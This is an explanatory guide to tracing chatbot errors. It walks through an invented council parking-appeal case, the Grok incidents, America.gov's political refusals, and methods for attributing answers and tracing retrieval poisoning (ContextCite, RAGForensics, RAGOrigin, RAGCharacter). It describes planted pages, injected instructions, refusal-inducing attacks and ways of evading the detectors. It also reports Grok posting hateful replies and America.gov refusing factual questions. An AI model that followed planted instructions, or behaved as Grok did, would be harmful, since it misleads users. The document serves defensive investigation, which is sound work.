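Official rules on keeping records of AI use cover part of this. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the US National Archives says that agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. An agency could keep every question and answer under that rule and still lack the passages and settings, so an operator needs a fuller list of its own for investigating faults.

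### Seven causes and how to test them

Investigators can find some causes of a wrong answer in the records. To find others, they need a replay, which means running the recorded question again with the same inputs or with one of them changed.

| Cause | Record to check | Useful replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or cropped screenshot | The logged conversation. A matching answer excludes fabrication, and the full text shows anything the user cropped out. | None. A replay can only show that the answer is possible. |
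| Retrieval failure, filled from model memory | The passage list. The right passage is missing and no other passage contains the claim. | Add the right passage to the saved context and see whether the answer changes. |
| Wrong, outdated or conflicting approved page | The page versions in the index that day, compared with the rule then in force | Correct the page in a test copy of the index. |
| Planted or altered document | The hash and the edit log. The text has no valid approval. | Remove the document from a test copy. |
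| Instruction in retrieved text | The raw text of every passage, including anything hidden from human readers | Delete the instruction and leave the rest of the passage. |
| The user's own text or earlier turns | The whole conversation, including pasted text | Ask the last question alone in a new conversation. |
| A change made by the operator | Dated versions of the model, system prompt, filters and search settings | Run the question under the old and new configurations. |

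Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking a screenshot, so the first row needs checking even if the person complaining seems honest. A missing log entry is weaker evidence than a matching one, because the resident may have the date wrong or the software may not have stored the conversation. Cropping is harder to dismiss as an accident. If the log shows that the resident first typed "answer every question with 14 days" and the screenshot leaves that out, the screenshot is genuine but misleading.

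An approved page with an error and a planted page look the same in the model's context, because both contain the false deadline that the model repeats. The investigator can tell them apart only by checking the approval record and the edit log. An attacker who used an officer's stolen password will appear in the log as that officer, so the investigator also has to ask the officer whether they made the edit.

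More than one row can apply at once. For example, an operator's change to the search may cause a retrieval failure. If no row fits, the model may have misread a correct passage.

### The 14-day answer

The council's log for the complaint, which is invented like the rest of the example, contains the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 16:20 |
| Conversation | One message: "got a ticket, how long have i got to fight it" |
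| Router label | A question that official guidance can answer |
| Passages sent to the model | "Pay a parking fine: lower rate" (0.67) and "Parking fines: what happens if you do nothing" (0.66) |
| Highest-scoring passage dropped | "Appeal a parking fine: time limit" (0.58) |
| Answer | "You have 14 days to appeal", with a link to "Pay a parking fine" |
| Final check | Passed |
| Latest change to settings | Minimum similarity score of 0.65 introduced on 10 September |

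The answer in the log matches the screenshot, so the resident did not invent it. The conversation has only one message, which contains no numbers and no instructions to the model. The user's text is therefore unlikely to have caused the wrong answer, though its informal wording may have contributed.

Next, the investigator checks the documents. The appeals page in the index gave 28 days, which was the rule in force, and the payment page correctly gave 14 days for the lower rate. Both pages' hashes match the approved versions, and the edit log shows no changes since the spring, so it is very unlikely that either page was wrong or altered. The investigator also reads the raw text of the two passages the model received and finds nothing addressed to a chatbot.

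The right passage, the one on appeals, never reached the model, which confirms a retrieval failure. Judging by the log, the software dropped the passage because it scored only 0.58, below a minimum score that someone had set four days earlier.

The investigator tests this with replays. Of 50 runs on the saved context, 38 produce the answer "14 days" and 12 produce a message that the answer cannot be found. When the investigator removes the minimum score and repeats the search, the results include the appeals passage again and all 50 runs produce the answer "28 days".

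The investigator still doesn't know whether the model took "14 days" from its memory or from the payment page, so they change 14 to 16 in a test copy of that page and run the question 50 more times. The model writes "16 days" in 37 of these runs and never writes 14. The figure therefore came from the payment page, and the model confused a payment deadline with an appeal deadline. The final check probably made the same mistake, since the number did appear in a passage.

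An operator's change to a setting thus caused a retrieval failure, which was followed by a misreading by the model. A complete report would cover the model's error, the setting, which affects every informally worded question on any subject, and the final check, which should have caught the error.

The investigator should also search the log for other residents who got the same wrong answer, because an error that draws one complaint has rarely happened only once. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system knows better than they do. Most residents who received the 14-day answer would therefore have had no reason to complain.

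### Why one replay proves little

The council's fault was easy to reproduce because it occurred in most runs. Many faults are rarer, since a language model usually chooses each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, an investigator who asks the question once has a 98% chance of getting a correct answer, and may wrongly conclude that the resident made up the faulty one.

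The formula for repeated injection attempts works here too. For a 2% fault and 100 independent runs, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

Fewer runs find much less:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 2% fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 150 | 95% |

Even 100 correct answers in a row do not rule out the fault, because a chatbot that answers wrongly 2% of the time would still get 100 right in a row 13% of the time. If $n$ runs show no fault, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 100 clean runs suggest a rate under 3%. For a chatbot that gets 1,000 questions a month about appeals, a 3% rate would still mean 30 wrong deadlines a month.

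It is also hard to identify the cause of a rare fault. Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of answers, and an investigator removes a suspect passage and then gets 100 correct answers. This would happen 13% of the time even if the passage had nothing to do with the fault. By contrast, the council's result of 38 wrong answers in 50 with the minimum score and none in 50 without it is far too large a difference to be chance.

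If a replay produces the wrong answer again, the investigator knows that the recorded inputs can produce it. To find out which input was responsible, the investigator must change one at a time.

The investigator also has to choose where the replay starts. Replaying the saved context tests only the answering model, while starting from the resident's question also tests the router, the search and the guardrails. If the saved context often produces the wrong answer but starting from the question does not, something earlier in the process has probably changed since the complaint, or it varies from run to run. If neither produces the wrong answer, the fault may be rare, or the supplier may have changed the model. Each run should bypass any store of previous answers, or 100 replays could return the same old answer 100 times.

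### How much answers vary without a fault

A few studies have measured how often repeated answers differ. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions and reports that the chatbots often answered reliably but showed clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

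TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the findings, gives examples from the test, which began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) and answered 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

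On 4 August, Gemini wrongly stated that 12,210 migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of the year. Full Fact's researchers worked out that the model had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, which left the arrivals on 1 August in the result. An investigator who saw only the wrong total might have blamed an outdated page or an invented figure. The arithmetic suggests that the source was correct and the model made a mistake in using it, as with the council's 14 days.

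Full Fact's daily testing is good at finding errors that users would meet, but it can't show whether an answer changed from one day to the next by chance or because the web pages or the model changed. To separate these causes, a tester has to ask the same question many times under fixed conditions. Testing once a day may also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, 70 days of testing would miss it about a quarter of the time.

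Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University came closer to measuring chance alone. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical wording, whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that in mid-2025, with GPT-5 mini, 80% of answers were correct and consistency averaged 86.8%. The model got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times, up from 66.3% with an older model a year earlier. For a few hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

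If every hypothesis had the same 80% chance of a correct answer on each run, the model would have been right all ten times on only about 11% of them (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The actual figure is far higher, so the errors must have clustered on a minority of hypotheses while the rest were stable. An investigator can therefore learn little about a particular complaint from an average rate of variation, and has to replay the resident's own question.

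Stable answers can also be wrong. The model correctly rejected unsupported hypotheses only 16.4% of the time, because its answers tended to agree with whatever statement it received. Asking again would mostly have produced the same mistake. Getting the same wrong answer on every replay points to a lasting cause in the inputs or the model, but does not show which.

Neither study tested a chatbot restricted to approved documents. With the right passage in the context, answers should vary less than they do for general knowledge or judgements about research. The council could measure the normal variation by running a few dozen routine questions 20 times each while nothing is known to be wrong. After a complaint, an investigator could compare the replays with those results.

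### Grok in May and July 2025

Operators seldom publish the results of such investigations. Elon Musk's company xAI has done so twice for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, both times to explain a scandal. Grok is not limited to approved documents, but the possible causes of its failures overlap with those in the council's case.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated topics. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, Grok's developer, xAI, said someone had changed the chatbot's prompt on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the person had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change, promised extra checks to stop employees from altering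 the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

Outsiders could have guessed much of this before xAI explained it. Many people had asked unrelated questions and received the same unrequested claim, so the cause was probably something their conversations shared, such as the system prompt, the model or a source the chatbot was searching, rather than anything a single user had typed. xAI then attributed the claim to a change in the prompt, but outsiders had no access log to check who had made the change or why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another incident earlier that year, in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

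In a worse failure on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies that evening. The next day Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", implying that what users had typed caused the failure. A few days later xAI gave a much more detailed account, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

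In that account, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations", meaning they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the bad replies stopped. They concluded that three passages had together led Grok to repeat hateful views already present in a thread. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

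Users' text did matter, as Musk had claimed, but an operator's change had made Grok more likely to copy it. The investigators needed to test the instructions in combination, because removing one line at a time covers only some of the eight ways that three lines can be present or absent. If each line were enough on its own to cause the bad replies, removing just one would change nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause.

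The July account is unusually specific, and outsiders could check parts of it. Posts on X show when they were posted, so a similar burst of replies before 11 p.m. on 7 July would have contradicted the explanation. People could also read xAI's published system prompt. But the published statement gives no rate of bad replies with and without each line, and outsiders could not repeat the tests without the old code.

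An edit to the published prompt was another possible cause because of its timing. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt after the repair still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had good evidence. If the replies stopped while that line remained, the line was probably not enough to cause them on its own. It may still have contributed, because xAI rebuilt other parts of the system at the same time.

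The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's accounts "easily falsified" and disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into offensive posts, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, which supports Johnston against Musk's first account. It is weaker evidence against the later account, in which an instruction that encouraged offence was also to blame.

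Later that month, xAI's newer model, Grok 4, gave the same name for a different reason. The software developer Simon Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The wrong answer came from retrieved text this time, so an investigator who assumed that the old instructions had returned would have searched the wrong logs. xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison links to the exact edit on GitHub.

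Published prompts make an operator's changes much easier to investigate, provided the operator uses the published version, but they do not reveal other causes. The Decoder points out that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour, so an outsider could not rule out the model itself as a contributing cause.

### America.gov's refusals

The White House has disclosed far less about America.gov, whose answers on the 2020 election changed soon after its launch on 29 September 2026. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the first refusals came that same day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next day, Lotz and her colleagues got a mixture of answers and refusals. The Straits Times' *US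 government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) and The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* report further tests, which do not all agree:

| When | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Fraud in the 2020 election | Answered | Weissert |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | The 2020 election | Refused | Weissert |
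| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020 | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 September, from Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Answered | Lotz |
| 30 September | Widespread fraud in 2020 | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history | Refused | The New Republic |
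| 30 September, by late afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Answered | Lotz |

The White House said only that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give people accurate and reliable information. The statement fits both a deliberate change to the chatbot's rules and no change at all. Lotz asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's guardrails, but the agency did not immediately reply.

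Outsiders can still rule out some causes. Several news organisations saw the refusals independently, so fabricated screenshots are not a serious possibility. A missing document is also unlikely. TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that an early answer had cited the National Archives' record of the electoral votes, and the reason given in the refusals was that the question was political, not that sources were lacking. A chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence, but here it fits the other evidence.

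The wording of the refusals suggests that a language model wrote them while following a general instruction to avoid political commentary. The New Republic quotes three replies that begin with "I do not provide political commentary" but end differently. The reply to a question about foreign aid ends with "estimates of deaths from legislation", and the reply to one about a budget law ends with "assessments of how legislation affected income groups". A simple filter would normally return the same sentence each time. The wording doesn't show whether someone added the instruction on 29 September or whether it had been there from the start and the model applied it unevenly.

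Reuse of stored answers, one of the innocent explanations Lotz reports, can account for only part of the pattern. America.gov says it may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours. If the operator had made a single change during the launch, answers stored before it should have expired that evening, so they could not explain why a colleague in Arkansas got an answer on 30 September. Either there were further changes, or the chatbot was answering inconsistently under the same rules, for instance because its two underlying models may have treated the question differently. Lotz also reports that different wordings sometimes got different responses, which could account for the conflicting results on inflation.

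The New Republic's headline says that Trump reprogrammed the chatbot, but its text says only that someone "appears" to have tweaked it. The best evidence that someone did is that at least five questions, on subjects from voter fraud to health insurance, got an answer on the first day and a refusal on the second. If the chatbot had refused each question at random half the time on both days, a given question would change this way 25% of the time, and all five would do so only about 0.1% of the time. That calculation applies only to questions chosen in advance, but people posted the ones that had changed, and anyone who got the same answer twice had nothing to report.

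A deliberate change is still quite likely, because the refusals began soon after embarrassing answers and covered many subjects. The answers returned on the second afternoon, which makes a single lasting change less likely, though the operator may have made a change and then reversed it. The public evidence doesn't show who would have made a change, or whether they wanted to protect the president or just to keep a government service out of politics. The dated versions of the system prompt and guardrails for those two days would show whether anyone made a change, and the access log would show who did.

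Without those records, outsiders could have built a stronger case by choosing their questions before looking for changes. They might have picked 20 political questions and 20 neutral ones, such as the price of a passport, and asked each several times a day, more than two hours apart, from different places. If refusals had risen sharply at the same moment in every place, but only for the political questions, chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

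## Tracing an answer to the text that caused it

An investigator who suspects that a passage caused a wrong answer can remove that passage from the saved context and run the question again. In another invented complaint, the council's chatbot has again told a resident, "You have 14 days to appeal." This time the log shows that the model received both the page with the correct 28-day limit and a page called "Parking appeals: quick guide", which wrongly gives the limit as 14 days.

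### Removing one passage

The investigator runs the question 50 times with all five passages, 50 times without the quick guide, and 50 times without the passage on parking permits:

| Passages in the context | Runs that answer "14 days" |
|---|---|
| All five | 46 of 50 |
| All except the quick guide | 1 of 50 |
| All except the permits passage | 45 of 50 |

Without the quick guide, the wrong answer almost disappears, so the guide caused it in nearly every run. Removing any passage shortens the context, which might change some answers by itself, but removing the permits passage instead lowered the number of wrong answers by only one, which could easily be chance. The one wrong answer that remained without the guide may have come from the payment page, which mentions 14 days for the lower rate.

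The investigator should edit the saved context rather than delete the page from the index and search again. A new search would put another passage in the deleted one's place, so two things would have changed at once.

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. An investigator needs contributive attribution. In the council's September complaint, a search for supporting text would have found nothing, but removing the misread payment page would probably have shown that the page caused the answer.

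### When two passages contain the same falsehood

Suppose that an attacker has planted two pages in the council's collection, and both give the limit as 14 days. The same test now produces these results:

| Passages in the context | Runs that answer "14 days" |
|---|---|
| All five | 46 of 50 |
| All except the first planted page | 45 of 50 |
| All except the second planted page | 46 of 50 |
| All except both planted pages | 1 of 50 |

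Removing either page alone doesn't change the answer, because the model can still take the false limit from the other. As with Grok's instructions, the investigator has to test the suspect pages in combination.

The investigator looks for the smallest set of passages whose removal stops the wrong answer. Removing all five passages would usually stop it too, but that wouldn't show which ones caused it. Five passages can form 31 different sets, so testing each set 50 times takes 1,550 runs. A computer can do that overnight, and the investigator can save time by starting with the passages that mention a deadline. With 20 passages, there would be more than a million sets to test.

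A quicker way to find suspects is to give the model one passage at a time, which takes only five tests. Either planted page would produce "14 days" by itself, but the payment page might too, since the model misread it in September when the appeals page was missing. A passage that can produce an answer alone did not necessarily cause it in the original context, so the investigator still has to confirm the result by removing the suspects together.

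Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, express both tests as formulas. They use them to help models choose better citations, but the formulas suit an investigation too. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and a set of sentences $E$ from that context,

$$\text{drop}(E)=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold}(E)=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)$$

The drop is large when removing the set makes the statement much less likely. The hold is close to zero or positive when the set alone is enough to produce the statement. If the council estimates the probabilities from its run counts, the drop is ln(0.92 ÷ 0.90), or 0.02, for the first planted page and ln(0.92 ÷ 0.02), or 3.8, for both pages together.

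### How ContextCite scores every sentence

Long contexts have too many sets to test one by one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, tests a random sample of them and estimates each source's effect from the results. A source can be a whole passage, but they mostly used sentences. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources.
2. Make a number of versions of the context, often 32, leaving out each source with a probability of one half.
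3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write the original answer. The model does not have to write a new one.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts this probability from the sources present in each version.
5. Use the weight of each source in the equation as its score.

The equation is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The left side, called the logit, converts a probability into a number that can take any value, as a sum of weights can. In the case with one false page, the answer's probability was 92% with the quick guide and 2% without it. The logits are 2.4 and −3.9, so the guide would score about 6.3 if its effect did not depend on the other passages. The genuine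 appeals page should get a negative score, because its 28-day limit makes "14 days" less likely.

To find the weights, the software minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-b-\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

The first part measures how badly the equation predicts the logits $y_j$ of the $n$ versions. The second part penalises weights other than zero, so most sources end up with a score of exactly zero. Statisticians call this method LASSO. It suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why so few versions are enough. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. One example with 98 sentences needed 32 versions, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

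Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original statement became. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including one that ranked sentences by similarity to the statement. An investigator should therefore not assume the passage most like the answer caused it.

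ContextCite can also help find injected instructions. On the small model Phi-3-mini, it ranked the injected text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks. On Llama 3 8B, it did so in 90 of 91 cases. The ContextCite paper summarises these results as "more than 95%", which is true only of Llama 3. In one failure, the injected instruction was to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The instruction changed only a detail, so other sentences had more influence on the answer as a whole. ContextCite can also analyse part of an answer, so an investigator should run it on the suspicious claim alone.

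The method takes as much extra computing as answering the question 32 more times. That is trivial for a few complaints a month, but scoring 10,000 answers would take 320,000 more runs of the model. It also needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text. An operator can calculate this for an open model, but not every supplier of a closed model provides it.

### Where ContextCite's scores can mislead

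Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the equation to fail when many sources contain the same information, because it assumes that each source adds a fixed amount. The method should still work with the council's two planted pages, since about a quarter of the random versions lack both. Each page would score about 3.2, half the score of a single false page. With five copies among ten passages, only one version in 32 would lack all five, on average. There is a 36% chance that all 32 versions would include at least one copy, in which case the software could not detect that the copies mattered. An investigator who notices that several passages make the same claim can treat them as one source and remove them together.

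A passage that supports the answer also scores low if the model drew the fact from its training instead. Low scores for every passage could therefore mean that the answer came from training or from a passage with undetected copies. Removing all the passages can help to separate these explanations. If the model still answers "14 days", the answer probably came from its training. If it declines to answer, either explanation remains possible, because a model instructed to use only the passages may decline when it has none.

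The method can also miss the source of a sentence that follows from an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method scores the second sentence with the first still in place, so the model can calculate the age from the first sentence without the source. The council's chatbot might write, "You have 14 days to appeal. Your last day is 20 October." An investigator who traces only the date might find no source, and should trace the first sentence instead.

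Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. If a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Removing whole passages, each with its heading, mostly avoids this problem.

### Judging each text with RAGForensics

ContextCite scores only text that reached the model. If an attacker has planted eight pages and the search returns five passages, each from a different planted page, the other three pages may rank just below the cutoff. The search would then return those three once the council deleted the first five.

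Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which keeps searching for such texts. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. The chatbot's own search retrieves the top k texts for the question.
2. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether the answer is correct and to explain its judgement briefly.
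3. The software sets aside the texts that the model has flagged and searches again.
4. The process stops when the model has cleared k texts.

After five planted texts, for instance, the second search might return five genuine ones and end the process. That would take ten judgements.

The developers tested RAGForensics on three sets of questions (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) and three attacks. Two attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, and the third planted instructions. For each combination of question set and attack, they collected 50 wrong answers, with five planted texts per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

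They then tried to make it fail, for example by adding to each planted text a note claiming that the text would produce the correct answer. In another test they inserted the correct answer itself. It missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts in any test.

RAGForensics flags texts by having a model judge what each one is meant to do, rather than by removing texts and checking whether the answer changes. This is quick, but it would also flag an honest page with an old deadline. Zhang and colleagues add a replay at the end, with the flagged texts removed. If the chatbot still gives the wrong answer, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. If the answer changes, that doesn't prove there was an attack, because removing an honest mistake would change the answer too.

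The paper states that its method cannot trace attacks that aim to produce random wrong answers instead of a chosen one. A random wrong answer reveals too little about which texts to look for.

### Scoring candidates with RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a later system that replaces the single judgement with a score. RAGOrigin is designed to work without access to the internals of the chatbot's model. Some of its developers also worked on RAGForensics.

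RAGOrigin first narrows the collection to a small set of candidates. It ranks every text by its similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of k texts. The chatbot's model answers the question from each group alone, and another model checks whether the answer matches the reported wrong answer. RAGOrigin stops once half of the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer.

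If the council's eight false pages ranked first, five would fill the first group and the other three would be in the second. Both groups might produce "14 days", but the third and fourth would not. The software would then stop with 20 candidates, including all eight false pages.

Each candidate $u$ gets a responsibility score with three parts:

$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{\overline{\text{ES}}(u)+\overline{\text{SC}}(u)+\overline{\text{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

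ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, so it is a second measure of whether the two are related. GC measures how likely the small model is to write the wrong answer after reading the text and the question. The bars mean the software puts the three measures on a common scale before averaging them. The genuine appeals page would score high on ES and SC because it is about the same subject, but its 28-day limit should give it a low GC.

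RAGOrigin sets its threshold separately for each case. A clustering program splits the candidate texts into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin flags the higher-scoring group, so nobody has to guess how many texts an attacker planted. However, the program always makes two groups, even if none of the texts are false or all of them are. In a test limited to the top five candidates, RAGOrigin missed 48% of the texts from one version of PoisonedRAG, probably because nearly all five were planted and the program still split them.

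In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks on five sets of questions, with collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and collected 100 wrong answers for each attack on each set. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine candidates and missed less than 1% of the planted texts. In further tests, attackers who knew how RAGOrigin worked added genuine text, other planted text or specially optimised characters to their pages. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found practically all the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the genuine candidates.

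If 12 of the council's 20 candidate pages are genuine and errors are independent, a 3% error rate means that about 31% of such investigations would wrongly flag at least one genuine page. An officer should therefore read every flagged page before removing it.

Tracing one wrong answer took up to about 2.2 seconds and cost at most $0.0004. The chatbot took about 1.3 seconds to answer a question. Tracing would probably be slower and more expensive for a council, because the developers ran the system on eight powerful graphics processors and the cost seems to cover only the calls to a commercial model. They report that RAGForensics takes about as long and costs about as much, though the original RAGForensics paper includes no figures for either.

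The same study ran both systems on the same attacks, so their error rates can be compared. These are the ranges for Natural Questions and HotpotQA:

| Attacks | Error | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that produce a chosen false answer | Genuine texts flagged | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| Five that produce a chosen false answer | Planted texts missed | 0–1% | 0% |
| Four that make the chatbot refuse to answer | Genuine texts flagged | 0–4% | 0–3% |
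| Four that make the chatbot refuse to answer | Planted texts missed | 54–87% | 0% |

The systems perform similarly when a text contains a false answer. RAGForensics does much worse when the attack makes the chatbot refuse, and the developers think this is because instructions in the planted texts also mislead the judging model. RAGOrigin measures the text's effect on the probability of the answer, so it does not rely on a model to judge the text. The RAGOrigin team ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the gap is large enough to matter to an operator investigating a sudden series of refusals.

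### Finding the exact words with RAGCharacter

Both of those systems flag whole stored texts. If someone changed "28 days" to "14 days" on the real appeals page, the systems would flag the entire page, which is the one residents most need. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which tries to find the responsible words within a passage.

Tracing works in two passes. While the chatbot answers normally, the software records each document's identifier, where each passage begins and ends, and the exact text that entered the prompt. If somebody later reports the answer, the software searches that record for short stretches of text that might be responsible. It masks them, leaves the surrounding words in place, and asks the model again, up to a set number of times. If masking a stretch makes the wrong answer disappear, the answer depended on that stretch. For comparison, the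 software can also remove the whole passage.

In the council's case, masking "14 days" on the altered page should stop the wrong answer, while masking the sentence on how to send an appeal should not. The investigator would then know which words to look for in the page's history. The same test would reveal a hidden instruction, even on an otherwise genuine page.

Cui and Liu tested the system on two sets of questions, five families of attack and six language models. They report that it had the best overall balance in their benchmark between finding the planted words and not marking too much text. They conclude that such tracing "can be feasible" with closed models. Their benchmark also measures how closely the marked characters match the planted ones, so those scores can't be compared with the page-level error rates of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. Every masked version requires another call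 to the model, so the amount of computing depends on how many stretches of text the investigator lets the system test.

RAGCharacter examines only text that entered the prompt, so it would not find false pages ranked just below the retrieval cutoff. An investigator could use RAGOrigin to find all the suspect pages and then use masking to find the responsible words on each one.

### What a traced passage can prove

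The three methods built for poisoning start from an answer that somebody has reported as wrong, and none of them checks whether it is. Suppose a resident mistakenly complains about the correct answer, "You have 28 days to appeal." RAGForensics would prompt its model to identify the texts that induce that answer and would probably flag the genuine appeals page. A council that automatically deleted flagged pages would then lose that page. An attacker could cause this deliberately by reporting correct answers. The RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter studies both assume that users report errors honestly, so an officer has to check the answer against the rule in force before running any of these tools.

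ContextCite can help find doubtful answers before anyone complains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether they supported the answer. This predicted wrong answers better than showing the model the whole context. The check would help catch misread passages, such as the payment page in September, but like the groundedness measures, it would miss answers based on a planted page.

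The tests also cover some kinds of error better than others. Most used short factual questions with one correct answer, such as how many episodes a television series has. Answers from a public service are often longer, and their worst fault may be an omission. If an instruction on a page makes the chatbot leave out the right to appeal, the answer may contain no false statement to trace. The investigator can still remove each passage in turn and count how often the missing advice appears with and without it.

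In the poisoning tests, the researchers planted the false texts themselves, so any text that produced the wrong answer was almost certainly part of the attack. In a real collection, an honest mistake or a misread sentence can also produce a wrong answer, and removing the text has the same effect whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a misreading.

Ordinary text can cause a failure even in a source that has been tampered with. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted optimised characters into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite identified a sentence from the original article, about a protester's suicide, as the main cause. The model also refused to discuss that sentence without the inserted characters. An investigator who knew only about the attack might have blamed the inserted characters.

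### From the text to the person

The removal test established that the quick guide caused the council's second 14-day answer. It cannot establish who put the number there or why. For that, the investigator needs the page's edit log, which is invented here:

| Time | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September, 09:12 | Officer A | Creates the quick guide, with a limit of 28 days |
| 21 September, 11:30 | Officer C | Approves it |
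| 28 September, 16:03 | Officer A | Changes "28 days" to "14 days" |
| 28 September, 16:20 | Officer C | Approves the change |
| 5 October, 10:40 | Officer B | Corrects a phone number |
| 5 October, 11:15 | Officer C | Approves the correction |

The resident got the wrong answer on 6 October. Officer B had edited the page most recently, but had nothing to do with the deadline. Tracing the answer to the words "14 days" is more useful than tracing it to the page, because the investigator has to find the first version that contains those words. The log must therefore keep the full text of every version, or at least the exact words that each edit changed.

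The investigator also has to show that this text reached the model. The hash of the passage in the chatbot's log should match the version from 5 October, and that version should have entered the index before the resident asked. If the passage matches no approved version, the edit log may not show who changed it.

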